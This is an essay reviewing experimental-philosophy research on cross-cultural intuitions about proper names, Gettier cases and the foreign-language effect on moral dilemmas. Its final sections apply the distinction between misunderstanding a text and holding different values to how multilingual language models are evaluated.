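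Under descriptivist theories, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. John's description is "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", which fits Schmidt, so on this view John is talking about Schmidt. Under causal-historical theories, a name refers to the person who originally received it, because speakers pass the name along in a chain that leads back to that person. John's chain leads back to Gödel, so John is talking about Gödel, whatever Gödel proved. Kripke thought John was clearly talking about Gödel, and almost all philosophers agreed, including most of Kripke's opponents.

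Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, doubted that everyone shares this intuition. Psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. What a name refers to depends on how well a person fits a description in descriptivist theories, and on where the name came from in causal-historical theories, so Machery and colleagues predicted that East Asians would give more descriptivist answers. They gave four stories to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. One was the Gödel story, and another had the same structure but was about an astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, who in the story becomes famous for a discovery he stole.

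On these two stories together, 56.5% of the American answers and 31.5% of the Hong Kong answers were causal-historical. On the Gödel story alone, the figures were 58% and 29%. The other two stories followed another of Kripke's examples, about the prophet Jonah, and describe a legend that changes over the centuries until nothing in it is true of the person who inspired it. The two groups didn't differ significantly on these stories, where 61.5% of the Americans' answers and 66% of the Hong Kong students' answers were causal-historical.

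The University of Hong Kong teaches in English and the students were fluent, but fluent readers can still miss a distinction that native speakers notice. Machery and colleagues report no comprehension check that would have caught this. But random mistakes can't explain the result. If some students had lost track of the Gödel story and guessed, their rate would have moved towards 50%, and it was far below that. The Jonah stories were also much longer, so weak English should have caused more trouble there. If language produced the gap, it must have led readers of the Gödel story towards one particular answer.

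### Lam's test in Cantonese

Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists?*, argued that the East-West gap reported in the 2004 study might reflect language competence rather than different intuitions about names. Lam gave three new stories in Cantonese to immigrants from a Cantonese community in Southern California, and the same stories in English to native English speakers. The questions asked whom a name referred to and whether a sentence containing the name was true. The two groups did not differ in the way the 2004 study would suggest.

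One of the stories concerned people whose only belief about Shakespeare is that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In the story, a German called Spencer wrote the play and died, and Shakespeare found it and published it as his own. Most of the Cantonese speakers said that these people are talking about Shakespeare when they use his name.

Lam also suggested how weak English might push readers towards descriptivist answers. Some names are little more than abbreviated descriptions. "Jack the Ripper", for example, refers to whoever committed a certain series of murders. The Hong Kong students may have mistaken "Gödel" for a name of this kind. (Machery and colleagues later replied that reading the name this way simply is a descriptivist intuition.)

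Lam changed both the language and the story. Either change could explain why the Cantonese speakers gave causal-historical answers, and so could their living in California.

### Was it the language or the story?

Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic intuitions*, separated the effects of language and story by testing each story in the other language. They gave a Chinese translation of the Gödel story to 71 students at the University of Hong Kong, and 61% chose the descriptivist answer. They also gave Lam's Shakespeare story in English to students at the same university, all native speakers of Cantonese or Mandarin, and 18 of the 19 usable answers were causal-historical. The table shows the share of causal-historical answers from Chinese participants for each combination of story and language.

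| Story | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 29% of 41 | 39% of 71 |
| Lam's Shakespeare story | 95% of 19 | a majority, in Lam's study |

Changing the story made a much larger difference than changing the language. The sample of 19 is very small, but 18 out of 19 would be very unlikely if the true rate were below about 74%, and even 74% is far above either result for the Gödel story. Ten more students read an English back-translation of Lam's Cantonese version, and all ten gave the causal-historical answer. So the choice of story best explains why Lam's results differ from those of the 2004 study.

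The table is less informative about whether weak English contributed to the original gap. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to Lam's story, which left little room for language to have an effect. On the Gödel story, causal-historical answers were 10 percentage points more common in Chinese than in English. With samples of this size, the true effect could be zero or as large as 28 points. The students also came from different years and were not randomly assigned to a language.

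A gap remained even when both groups read the story in their own language. In 2010, 62% of 82 Americans who read the Gödel story in English gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 39% of the Hong Kong students who read it in Chinese. Chance would rarely produce a 23-point gap between groups of this size. Reading in a second language may have widened the original gap, but it can't easily account for all of it.

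Machery and colleagues argue that Lam's story might lead even descriptivists to give causal-historical answers. In the Gödel story, most people who know the name know only the false claim about the theorem. Lam's story is about one ill-informed group, which suggests that everyone else knows more. A descriptivist might therefore rely on the fuller description that other people associate with Shakespeare, as the author of *Hamlet*, *Macbeth* and the sonnets. The only play he didn't write in the story is *Romeo and Juliet*, so he still fits most of that description.

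The answer options also differ. Lam asked whether people who say "Shakespeare" are talking about Shakespeare or Spencer, which nearly gives the answer away. Readers of the Gödel story choose between "the person who really discovered" the theorem and the person who took the manuscript. Describing the two people instead of naming them avoids the hint, but it made the question much harder to translate.

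### Translating "the person who"

Chinese and Japanese have no articles, so a fluent translation of "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" has a bare noun, "person", where English has "the person". Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation in Judgments about Reference*, argue that this changed the question. The Japanese noun *inu* can mean a dog, the dog, dogs in general or the species. The rest of a sentence often shows which is meant, but any of these meanings can follow "John is talking about".

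The English sentence "John is talking about a perpetual motion machine" can be true although no such machine exists, because it describes what John has in mind. Suppose a Japanese reader understands "person who really discovered the theorem" in the same way. John has in mind someone who discovered the theorem, and it has never occurred to him that someone might have stolen a manuscript. So this reader will choose the supposedly descriptivist answer, even if they are certain that "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

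Back-translation would not have revealed the problem, because English requires an article and the translator would have supplied one. In 2015, Sytsma and colleagues translated several versions of the question into Japanese and gave back-translations to a new group of Americans. Jincai Li (2021) reports in *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions* that these Americans answered in roughly the same way as those who had read the original English. This suggested that the translation was good, but both groups had read "the person who".

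Izumi and colleagues therefore rewrote the Japanese answer options and tested them on students at a Japanese university. They added three things:

- the word *sono*, which means roughly "that" and often does the work of "the";
- the phrase "who appeared in the text", to point back to the men in the story;
- clarifying phrases, which describe the discoverer as someone John doesn't know, and the thief as someone people widely but wrongly believe to have discovered the theorem.

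Of the 111 students who read the plain wording, 30.6% gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 50% of the 110 who read the wording with all three additions. A second experiment tested the additions separately on 1,062 students, with 210 to 215 reading each version.

| Japanese answer options | Causal-historical answers |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | 37% |
| With *sono* | 36% |
| With *sono* and "who appeared in the text" | 44% |
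| With the clarifying phrases only | 62% |
| With all three additions | 55% |

Rewording the answers within Japanese changed the result by up to 25 points, as much as the gap between the two countries in 2004. Any comparison between languages is therefore unreliable if it uses only one translation of this question.

The experiment gives less support to the explanation about articles. If the missing "the" had caused the descriptivist answers, adding *sono* should have reduced them, but on its own it had no effect. *Sono* isn't an exact equivalent of "the", since it can also introduce a plural, and Izumi and colleagues accept that their prediction about it failed. The clarifying phrases accounted for almost all of the effect. They may have ruled out the unwanted reading of the noun, because John doesn't have in mind "a discoverer I don't know", but they may also have helped for a reason unrelated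 to Japanese.

### Clarified Japanese and clarified English

The clarifying phrases were based on ones that researchers had already used in English. Sytsma and Livengood noticed in 2011 that the Gödel question doesn't specify a point of view. John would say he is talking about the man who discovered the theorem, but the narrator knows that Gödel stole it. As Jincai Li reports, Sytsma and Livengood gave groups of Americans different versions of the question. When asked whom John thinks he is talking about, 22% gave the causal-historical answer. The figure was 39.4% with the original question, 57.4% when the wording favoured the narrator's point of view, and about 74% when clarifying phrases made that point of view explicit.

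Clarifying the question therefore increases causal-historical answers in English as well as in Japanese. Izumi and colleagues compare the 50% who gave such answers in their first experiment with the 56.5% of Americans who did in 2004, and suggest that Japanese and English speakers may not differ. But only the Japanese students had read a clarified question. A fairer comparison is with the 2015 study by Sytsma and colleagues, in which 68.5% of 143 English speakers gave causal-historical answers to the clarified English question.

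The size of the gap depends on which Japanese version we use. The version with only the clarifying phrases (62%) gives a gap of 6.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. This version is closest in content to the clarified English, but its nouns are still bare. The version with all three additions gives a gap of 13.5 points in the second experiment and 18.5 in the first, both too large to attribute comfortably to chance. It has something like an article, but its options are so long that they may have confused readers.

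Izumi and colleagues respond to the 68.5% figure by arguing that the English and Japanese phrases still aren't equivalent, so a gap between the results wouldn't establish a cultural difference. This is reasonable, but it also undermines their comparison with 56.5%. Their experiments show that earlier Japanese results exaggerated the gap, perhaps greatly, but not that the gap disappears.

A small detail of translation can affect the answers. When Sytsma and colleagues asked their clarified question in Japanese, 41.2% of 51 people gave the causal-historical answer, about 21 percentage points fewer than with the clarifying phrases of Izumi and colleagues. The English version used the phrase "unbeknownst to John" in describing the discoverer, while the Japanese version added a separate remark in brackets, "John doesn't know this". Izumi and colleagues point out that "this" could refer to the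 whole sentence, which would mean that John doesn't know whom he is talking about.

### Thirteen studies together

van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, combined 13 studies, with 4,691 participants and 61 tests of individual stories. Their main measure is a ratio, the share of Westerners who give causal-historical answers divided by the share of East Asians who do. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall.

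| Stories included | Westerners | East Asians | Ratio | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 58% | 50% | 1.18 | 0.96 to 1.44 |
| Gödel stories in the original form | 55% | 36% | 1.36 | 1.03 to 1.80 |
| Gödel stories with a clarified point of view | 66% | 39% | 1.31 | 1.17 to 1.47 |

(The ratios use only tests that included both groups, so they don't equal the first percentage divided by the second.)

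On average, there is an East-West difference on the Gödel stories, since the confidence interval for the average ratio (1.20 to 1.54) excludes 1. But the next study could find almost no difference, or one more than twice as large as the average. Van Dongen and colleagues found no clear difference on all the other stories. Across all stories, East Asians gave descriptivist and causal-historical answers about equally often, so the evidence doesn't support calling them descriptivists in general.

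The clarified row is based on only six tests, three of which compared the two groups. It also appears to leave out the clarified Japanese wordings from Izumi and colleagues, which van Dongen and colleagues classified separately. Including them would raise the East Asian figure and probably narrow the gap.

Van Dongen and colleagues also examined whether features of the studies, including the language of the test, explained why their results differed. Language was not a significant predictor, which counts slightly against Lam's explanation. But for the East Asian answers, the analysis fitted 22 predictors to only 46 results, so it could easily have missed a real effect of language. The significant predictors for these answers were mostly the use of particular stories.

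The Western results also vary widely. On the original English Gödel question, the share of causal-historical answers was 39% in one American sample and 58% and 62% in two others. More recently, Toorman and Haukioja's *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* reported 74% among 85 British people. These groups were all native English speakers who read essentially the same question, yet their results span 35 points. Some of that is chance, but comparing one Western group with one East Asian group can clearly mislead about the size of the gap.

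Language may explain why a replication in a 2018 project led by Florian Cova failed to find the original effect. Some of the meta-analysis team ran the replication with 181 participants, and the Westerners were Dutch. Van Dongen and colleagues list no departure from the 2004 design except the samples, so the Dutch participants presumably read the stories in English, which would make both groups second-language readers. If weaker English had caused the original gap, we would expect the gap to shrink here. But Van Dongen and colleagues say the failure isn't surprising given how much the results vary, and one failed replication can't distinguish the language explanation from chance.

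### Studies in people's own languages

A better way to test Lam's explanation is to see whether the gap appears when everyone reads their first language. Islam and Baggio (2020), in *Kripkeans of the world, unite!*, tested people from Norway and Bangladesh, 75 in English and 60 in their native languages. They replicated the pattern of the 2004 study and conclude that the cross-cultural difference is real, but deny that it shows a preference for descriptivism. Nearly everyone who didn't give a causal-historical answer responded as if the question were about the person John had in mind, a reading that the phrase "talking about" allows. Bangladesh is in South Asia, so its results can't simply be added to the evidence about Chinese and Japanese speakers.

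In *What is in a Name?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested participants in their native language and asked questions to check their comprehension. They told stories to 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, all about seven years old, and to 47 adults in each country. In one story, a dog called Max wins the Super Dog Race and runs off. Pickles comes second, but the announcer thinks Pickles won and tells the newspapers. Years later, Emily, who has heard only this false report about Pickles, says, "Pickles was the dog that won the Super Dog Race." Participants had to say whether she was right.

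If "Pickles" refers to whichever dog fits Emily's description, it refers to Max and her statement is true. If it refers to the dog that was originally given the name, her statement is false. The table shows the share of causal-historical answers and the accuracy on control statements, which were plainly true or false.

| Group | Causal-historical answers | True controls correct | False controls correct |
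|---|---|---|---|
| American children | 60% | 86% | 85% |
| Chinese children | 37% | 80% | 80% |
| American adults | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Chinese adults | 48% | 91% | 99% |

The cultural difference on Emily's statement was significant and did not differ reliably between children and adults. The two cultures didn't differ significantly on the controls, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. A general reluctance among Chinese participants to contradict a speaker is also unlikely, since Chinese adults rejected 99% of the plainly false statements. The reading that Izumi and colleagues describe also doesn't arise in the same way, because participants didn't have to decide which description completes the phrase "John is talking about".

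The controls show that people followed the plot and could reject a false statement, but not that they understood the question about Emily in the same way. One of the authors translated the stories into Chinese, and the study used only that translation. There were only two critical stories, so an awkward phrase in one could have a large effect.

Larger samples give similar results. In *Cross-cultural variation and perspectivalism* (2023), Jincai Li calls the difference on Gödel stories strong and robust, citing among other work a US-China replication by Cao and colleagues that covered 12 tasks in cognition and perception. Five later online studies compared answers from more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers with published results for English speakers. They found a robust difference on a modern version of the Gödel story, but no consistent difference on Jonah stories or on Twin Earth stories, which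 concern words such as "water". Differences in recruitment between these studies and the earlier English ones could have contributed to the gap.

Weak English may have made the first result larger, but it is a poor explanation for the whole difference, because the gap has also appeared in tests in Chinese and Japanese and among children listening to their first language. The gap's size depends heavily on wording, and the gap seems to be specific to stories like Gödel's, which is hard to reconcile with a broad cultural difference in how names work.

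### Do the answers reveal a theory of names?

Chinese and American readers could understand every word of the story about Pickles and still answer from different points of view. Jincai Li's experiments support this explanation. When the question left the point of view open, Chinese participants tended to adopt the speaker's, while Americans kept to their own. When the question specified a point of view, both groups could adopt it and gave similar answers. Most of the Chinese participants who said Emily was right gave reasons such as "from her perspective" or "as far as she knows".

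The philosopher Michael Devitt interprets these reasons differently, suggesting that Chinese participants may call Emily right because she isn't to blame for her mistake. Jincai Li replies that people can't decide whether she is blameless without considering what she knows, so the two accounts are nearly the same. On either account, participants could call Emily right without thinking that the name "Pickles" refers to Max, so a "descriptivist" answer is weak evidence of a descriptivist view of names.

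The causal-historical answers are also hard to interpret. Ding and Liu distinguish descriptions of brute facts, such as who discovered the theorem, from descriptions of social facts, such as who is famous for discovering it. Gödel fits the social description even in Kripke's story, so a reader could give the "causal-historical" answer for a descriptivist reason. They found that this ambiguity changes the proportions of the two answers, but they don't think it explains away the difference between cultures.

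Toorman and Haukioja tested the method itself by replacing the names with words for tools and games. In one of their stories, students in Hong Kong hear only that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but these instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Toorman and Haukioja think a tool's function plausibly determines what its name applies to, so a causal-historical theory shouldn't hold for "magnometer". If the method works, few people should give the answer that counts as causal-historical.

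In Toorman and Haukioja's second experiment, each British participant read one story. For the Gödel story, 74% gave the causal-historical answer when the story used a person's name, 49% when it was about a tool and 31% when it was about a game. These differences are large, so this version of the test may still detect something about names. But for the dog race story the figures were 75%, 61% and 71%, so most of the causal-historical answers to it may have nothing to do with names in particular. Readers might just be repeating what the narrator told them. Toorman and Haukioja tested no East Asian participants, but they conclude that any cultural variation in such tests must be in something other than theories of reference.

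Wording can also change the results within one culture. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, asked Americans to judge statements containing a name. In one test, participants read about the astronomer who stole his discovery and judged whether "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" was true. According to Toorman and Haukioja, 81% gave the causal-historical answer to this question and 95% gave it to another about the same story. In 2004, Americans gave that answer 56.5% of the time on the two Gödel-type stories. In seven of their eight tests of how people use names, Devitt and Porot didn't find the variation that earlier work had reported. It would be useful to run these tests with Chinese speakers, because participants don't have to say whom anyone is talking about or read about a misinformed speaker such as Emily.

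### The Gettier cases

In a Gettier case, someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck. For example, a woman might look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier and so form a true belief about the time. Philosophers generally say that she doesn't know the time. In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that East Asian students were more willing than Western students to say that people in such cases have knowledge. This result was one of the reasons for the 2004 experiment on names.

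The 2001 participants were students at an American university who read the stories in English, and only 23 East Asian students responded to the best-known case. Later studies in English didn't find the difference. A large international team that included Machery and Stich then tested Gettier cases in 17 languages and found that people in most places share the philosophers' judgement. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* says that many other reported differences between demographic groups have failed to replicate.

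It is easier to check whether participants understood a Gettier case than whether they understood the Gödel story. A researcher can ask whether the woman's belief was true and whether she had a good reason for it, and neither answer settles whether she had knowledge. In the Gödel story, asking who discovered the theorem tests whether participants followed the plot, but asking whom John means is the question under study. The Gettier difference disappeared even when researchers kept the test in English, so the original result is more likely due to chance in a small sample than to language.

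## Can a difference in understanding always be separated from a difference in values?

Comprehension probes rely on the assumption that people first understand a question and then judge it. The dispute about the name "Gödel" produced an argument that these steps can't always be separated. Lam suggested that weak English had led Hong Kong students to take "Gödel" for an abbreviated description, like "Jack the Ripper". Machery and colleagues answered that taking the name this way is the same as having the descriptivist intuition. If they are right, Lam has only redescribed the students' answers, and no probe could separate the supposed misunderstanding from the intuition.

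### When is a different reading a mistake?

Machery and colleagues add that calling the students confused would beg the question, because it would assume that "Gödel" refers causal-historically for them, which the experiment was meant to test. They also reject the claim that names that abbreviate descriptions aren't really names, because they behave like any other name in a sentence and Kripke himself counted "Jack the Ripper" as a name.

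Their reply is weaker for the students who read the story in English. A Spanish speaker who thinks the English word "eventually" means "possibly", as *eventualmente* does, is mistaken even if the whole class agrees, because English speakers settle what English words mean. A student could misread an English name in the same way. But about four in ten of the Americans also gave the descriptivist answer to the Gödel story. If native speakers disagree that much, their usage can hardly show that a foreign reader is wrong.

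The reply is much stronger for the students who read the story in Chinese, most of whom also gave the descriptivist answer. They are native speakers, so it would take a lot of evidence to show that most of them are wrong about how names work in Chinese, though they may still have lost track of the plot or misunderstood the question.

Some of that evidence could come from what else a reader accepts. Someone who takes "Gödel" to mean "whoever proved the theorem" should find the sentence "Gödel did not prove the theorem" contradictory. Yet readers of the story are asked to suppose this, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out in a 2004 blog post. A reader who accepts the supposition and still gives the descriptivist answer may think that John uses the name differently from the narrator, or may not be treating the name as an abbreviation. We could find out which by asking the reader a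 few more questions about sentences like this one.

Researchers could also tell readers that the man had been called Gödel since childhood, before anyone proved the theorem. Readers who then changed their answer would have been mistaken the first time by their own standards, while those who kept it probably have the intuition. So the argument that the misreading "just is" the intuition works only if the answer is our only evidence of how the reader understood the name.

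### Two ways of talking about someone

Readers can also disagree because a question has two correct readings. Kripke described two men who see someone raking leaves in the distance and take him for Jones, although he is Smith. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" The question is about Jones in one sense, because the name stands for him in the men's language, and about Smith in another, because he is the person they have in mind. Philosophers call Jones the semantic reference and Smith the speaker's reference.

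Kirk Ludwig and Max Deutsch objected that the question of whom John is "talking about" could be asking either whom he has in mind or whom the name stands for. Kripke's claim was about what the name stands for, so readers who say whom John has in mind aren't disagreeing with Kripke. Heck defends this objection in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*. All John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem, so he might easily say "Gödel must have studied really hard", which is in a sense a remark about whoever proved it.

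Machery and Stich replied that the story mentions no particular remark by John, so the question must be about the name itself. Heck tested this reasoning with a story about Grace, a ten-year-old who believes her neighbour Bob's tales of his career in professional baseball. Bob never played, but Lily, who lives in the same apartments, did. Grace has never met her. Heck asked 39 people whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". The phrase fits only Lily, but 38 chose Bob. Heck's story doesn't mention a particular remark either, so leaving one out doesn't make people answer about the words themselves.

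Machery and Sytsma, joined by their former opponent Deutsch, reworded the question to ask whom John is "actually talking about", regardless of whom he intends to talk about, and the answers hardly changed. Heck gave the same wording to 43 students with a story in which two people mistake a hired pool cleaner for their neighbour, Smith. If the wording made readers think about what the name stands for, nearly all should have chosen the neighbour, but 23 chose the cleaner. These were small, informal tests, and Jincai Li says a controlled experiment would be more convincing. The people in the pool story are also looking at the cleaner, while John has never seen either Gödel or Schmidt.

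Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch then changed the story itself. John now remarks that Gödel probably won many awards for the theorem. Schmidt died before anyone could have given him an award, so readers thinking of the person John has in mind should choose the thief. Anyone who still chooses Schmidt would have to be answering about the name. The two groups still differed, with 74% of Americans and 56% of Chinese participants choosing the thief. Heck replies that John believes the prizewinner and the discoverer are the same man, and so has both in mind. A reader could therefore choose Schmidt and still be answering about John's intentions.

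Heck's objection explains why the two groups differ only if Chinese participants more often take the question to be about the speaker's intentions. If they do, neither group has misunderstood it, and both would pass any comprehension probe. Schwarz suggested adding the option "both answers are ok", which would at least show how many participants notice both readings.

### Is Emily right?

Jincai Li gives a reason why Chinese and American readers might choose different readings. In 2007, the psychologists Wu and Keysar had people follow instructions from a partner who couldn't see all the objects on the table. Chinese participants were better than Americans at ignoring the objects the partner couldn't see. Li therefore predicted that Chinese readers would answer from the misinformed character's point of view more often than American readers.

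One of Li's four stories follows the same pattern as the one about Pickles. A man called Basil secretly builds a hospital, a builder called Flint gets the credit, and Emily, who knows only the false version, says Flint built it. Each participant read all four stories in one of three versions. The table shows how often participants answered "no". In the first row, "no" counts as the causal-historical answer.

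| Question | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Is Emily right? | 90% | 32% |
| Will Emily's teacher, who believes the same false story, give her extra credit? | 33% | 23% |
| Kermit, who knows the true story, says the same thing as Emily. Is he right? | 95% | 85% |

Both groups kept track of who knew what, so the 58-point gap in the first row can't come from a failure to follow the story. In a second experiment, 73 Chinese participants each answered one question of each kind. They said "no" 44% of the time about Emily, 12% about the teacher and 77% about Kermit, so the same people could take different points of view.

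But the agreement in the last two rows doesn't show that the groups share a view of names. The philosopher Nicolò D'Agruma points out that both theories of names predict the same answers to those questions. The teacher will give Emily credit whomever "Flint" refers to. Li replies that these two versions are there for comparison, and that the question about Emily is the one that bears on reference.

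The reasons participants gave don't settle what explains the first row. One wrote, "We cannot blame the innocent people. From Emily's perspective, she is right", which fits both Li's explanation and Devitt's. Devitt also denies that the question is ambiguous, arguing that who built the hospital doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, just as whether it rained at Trump's inauguration doesn't. Li answers that some participants complained of feeling torn because Emily seemed right in one sense and wrong in another.

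Two other results are harder to reconcile with Li's explanation. When Sytsma and colleagues specified a point of view in the Gödel question, the share of causal-historical answers ranged from 31% to 69% among English speakers but stayed at roughly 30% to 40% among Japanese speakers. Beebe and Undercoffer (2016), in *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions*, examined the effect of perspective, among other factors, and concluded that the cross-cultural difference was robust.

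Li suspects that the Japanese rewordings didn't specify the point of view as intended. This is plausible, because other clarifying phrases did change Japanese answers in experiments by Izumi and colleagues. So point of view probably explains much of the gap on stories like Emily's, but it is less clear how much it explains on the original Gödel story.

If Li is right, the groups differ in how readily they consider what another person could have known. That difference might be closer to a value, at least if people take Emily's side because they think it unfair to hold her ignorance against her. Either way, it is not a failure of comprehension or a theory of names.

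### Do people disagree, or use a word differently?

A Briton who says there are biscuits in the kitchen and an American who says there are none may both be right, because they use "biscuit" for different things. Ichikawa (2011) recounts in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology* that Ernest Sosa suggested a similar explanation for reported differences in intuitions about knowledge. East Asian participants might use "knowledge" for something that depends partly on one's community, and Western participants for something that doesn't. One group could then deny that a character has knowledge and the other affirm it without disagreeing.

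Ichikawa accepts that participants might mean different things by "knowledge", as Sosa suggests, but finds this implausible without specific evidence. If Sosa were right, we couldn't report that some participants thought the character had knowledge, because they would have been talking about something else. We don't usually conclude that people mean something different just because they apply a word in an unusual way. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. He means the same thing by "arthritis" as his doctor does, but he is wrong about his thigh.

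Critics also object that people who mean different things by a word may still disagree about what to do. Suppose two groups agree that people should believe only what they know, but use "know" differently. They will give conflicting advice about what to believe, even if each is right about what it calls knowledge. The conflict is even clearer with a word like "permissible". If one group calls it permissible to rob outsiders and another doesn't, the outsiders may still be robbed, even if the groups mean different things by the word.

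Later studies of Gettier cases didn't find the difference that Sosa was trying to explain, but his argument could apply to any difference between languages, so we still need a way to test it. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests taking away the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. Without it, the Briton and the American would agree at once about what is in the kitchen.

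### Dilemmas in a second language

Bilingual people can give different moral verdicts on a dilemma depending on which of their languages they read it in, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. This is useful evidence here because researchers can assign the language at random, so the groups reading in each language should have the same values on average.

The best-known study is *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) by Albert Costa and colleagues. In its main dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Among 317 people from several countries, 20% would push him when they read the dilemma in their native language and 33% when it was in a foreign one. A second experiment with 725 Spanish and English speakers found a larger gap, 18% against 44%. It also included a milder dilemma, in which pulling a switch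 diverts the trolley towards one person. The share who would pull the switch was 81% in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

Random guessing can't explain the foreign-language readers' answers. If those who misunderstood the footbridge dilemma chose at random, about 81% of readers would have to have misunderstood it to raise the share who chose to push from 18% to 44%. The same amount of guessing would have lowered the share who chose to pull the switch from 81% to about 56%, but that share hardly changed. Readers could still have missed something specific to the footbridge dilemma, such as how violent the push is.

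Several meta-analyses, including Circi and colleagues (2021) and Stankovic and colleagues (2022), have since found that the effect is real but small on average and varies between studies. A smaller effect is easier to explain by poor comprehension. For example, if about 22% of readers guessed, the rate would rise from 18% to 25%, while the rate for the switch would fall from 81% to about 74%, a drop that a study of ordinary size could easily miss. Many of the studies also relied on people's own ratings of how well they knew the language, which are a poor substitute for questions about the dilemma.

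Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, so people feel less horror at pushing a man to his death to save five others. If so, people reading in a foreign language would pay less attention to rules such as the one against killing, but about as much attention to how many people live as they would in their native language. A single dilemma can't test this, because someone who pushes the man may care more about the five, care less about the rule, or just be more willing to act.

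The CNI model, devised by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, separates these possibilities. Each dilemma comes in four versions. In two of them a moral norm forbids the action and in the other two a norm requires it, and in each pair the benefits of acting are larger than the costs in one version and smaller in the other. The model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability *C*. If not, the person follows the norm with probability *N*, and if neither decides the matter, does nothing with probability *I*. When a norm forbids the action but its benefits are larger, as on the footbridge, the chance of acting is

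*P*(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

When the benefits are smaller, the first *C* drops out, so the difference between the two rates is *C*. Comparing these rates with those from the two versions in which a norm requires the action gives *N*.

Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied the model to the foreign-language effect in 2019. They found that people were less sensitive to norms in a foreign language, as the emotional explanation predicts, but also less sensitive to consequences, which it doesn't predict. The general preference for inaction did not clearly change.

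Poor comprehension would produce the same pattern. For example, an invented group of readers might have *C* = 0.10, *N* = 0.70 and *I* = 0.60, and misunderstand a fifth of the dilemmas in their second language. When they misunderstand one, they fall back on their preference for inaction and act 40% of the time. The table shows how often they act.

| Version | Native language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
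| Norm forbids acting, benefits larger | 21% | 25% |
| Norm forbids acting, benefits smaller | 11% | 17% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits larger | 84% | 75% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits smaller | 74% | 67% |

In the second language, *C* falls to 0.08 and *N* to 0.55, while *I* stays the same. These readers only misread some of the stories, but the first row alone would suggest that they had become more concerned with saving lives.

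The CNI result therefore fits poor comprehension better than weaker emotion alone. But tired readers might understand every fact and put less effort into weighing them, which would also lower both numbers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask readers after each dilemma who would die and what the norm required.

Even those questions wouldn't show whether readers had understood how terrible the push would be. Someone who can report that the man dies but feels little about it has, in one sense, understood the sentence. Whether that person has fully understood the situation depends partly on what we mean by "understood".

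### What counts as a model's value?

The word "value" is ambiguous when researchers apply it to language models. It may mean a disposition to respond to certain sentences in a certain way, or a judgement about a situation that the model has understood. If a model condemns a Hindi story because it has mixed up the thief and the man who stops him, its values in Hindi are different in the first sense, but its answer is not evidence about its values in the second sense.

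Suppose a woman working abroad writes to a model in Amharic. The cousin who found her the job keeps her passport and her wages, and she asks whether it would be wrong to leave without telling him. The model answers that her cousin is looking after her and that she owes him loyalty, so she stays. The model may have taken "keeps" to mean "keeps safe". Or it may have understood that the cousin is withholding her money but still put family loyalty first, which it would not have done in English. She loses her wages in either case, so the distinction makes no difference to her.

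The model's developer needs to know whether the model understood the message. If it did, examples of better advice in Amharic might fix the problem. If it didn't, those examples could teach it to advise leaving whenever someone mentions a relative and a passport, even to a woman who asked her aunt to keep her passport in a safe. To find out, the developer could ask the model to describe in English what the cousin is doing, or add a sentence to the message saying that he refuses to return the passport. If the added sentence changes the advice, the model probably missed the point of the original message.

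The first sense of "value" is more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to offer in Amharic, because it covers everything the model does to its users. It is also easier to measure, since it needs no comprehension probe. But it would be odd to call a response a value if it changed whenever someone reworded the question. Values in this sense are also a poor basis for predicting what the model will do in new cases, because a model that misreads one message about a passport may read the next one correctly.

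Machery and colleagues' defence of the students is less convincing for a model, where it would mean that the model's reading of "keeps" just is its judgement. The students who read the story in Chinese were among the people whose usage decides what Chinese words mean. A model has no such role in Amharic, so if Amharic speakers agree about the sentence and the model reads it differently, the model is wrong.

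A model can also differ across languages in only one of the two senses when it reads the text correctly. If an instruction to reason in Chinese changes its verdict on a story about a family, its disposition depends on the reasoning language, but it may be applying the same judgement to a family that it now assumes is Chinese.

### Words for family duty

Some moral words have no exact equivalent in another language. The Chinese word *xiao* refers to what children owe their parents, including care, obedience and respect, and someone who fails in this is *buxiao*. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it is *buxiao* for a son to move his mother into a care home so he can take a job abroad. The English version might use "unfilial", which is a rare word, or "disrespectful", or just "wrong". If the model's Chinese answer is that the son is *buxiao* and its English answer is that he has done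 nothing wrong, the two answers are consistent, because an act can fall short of one duty and still be right overall.

Following Chalmers's suggestion, the researcher could leave the word out and ask more specific questions. Should the son turn down the job? Is it enough if he pays for good care and visits twice a year? May his sister blame him for going? If the model gives the same answers in both languages, the original difference probably came from the word. If it tells the son to stay when asked in Chinese and to go when asked in English, *buxiao* can't be the whole explanation.

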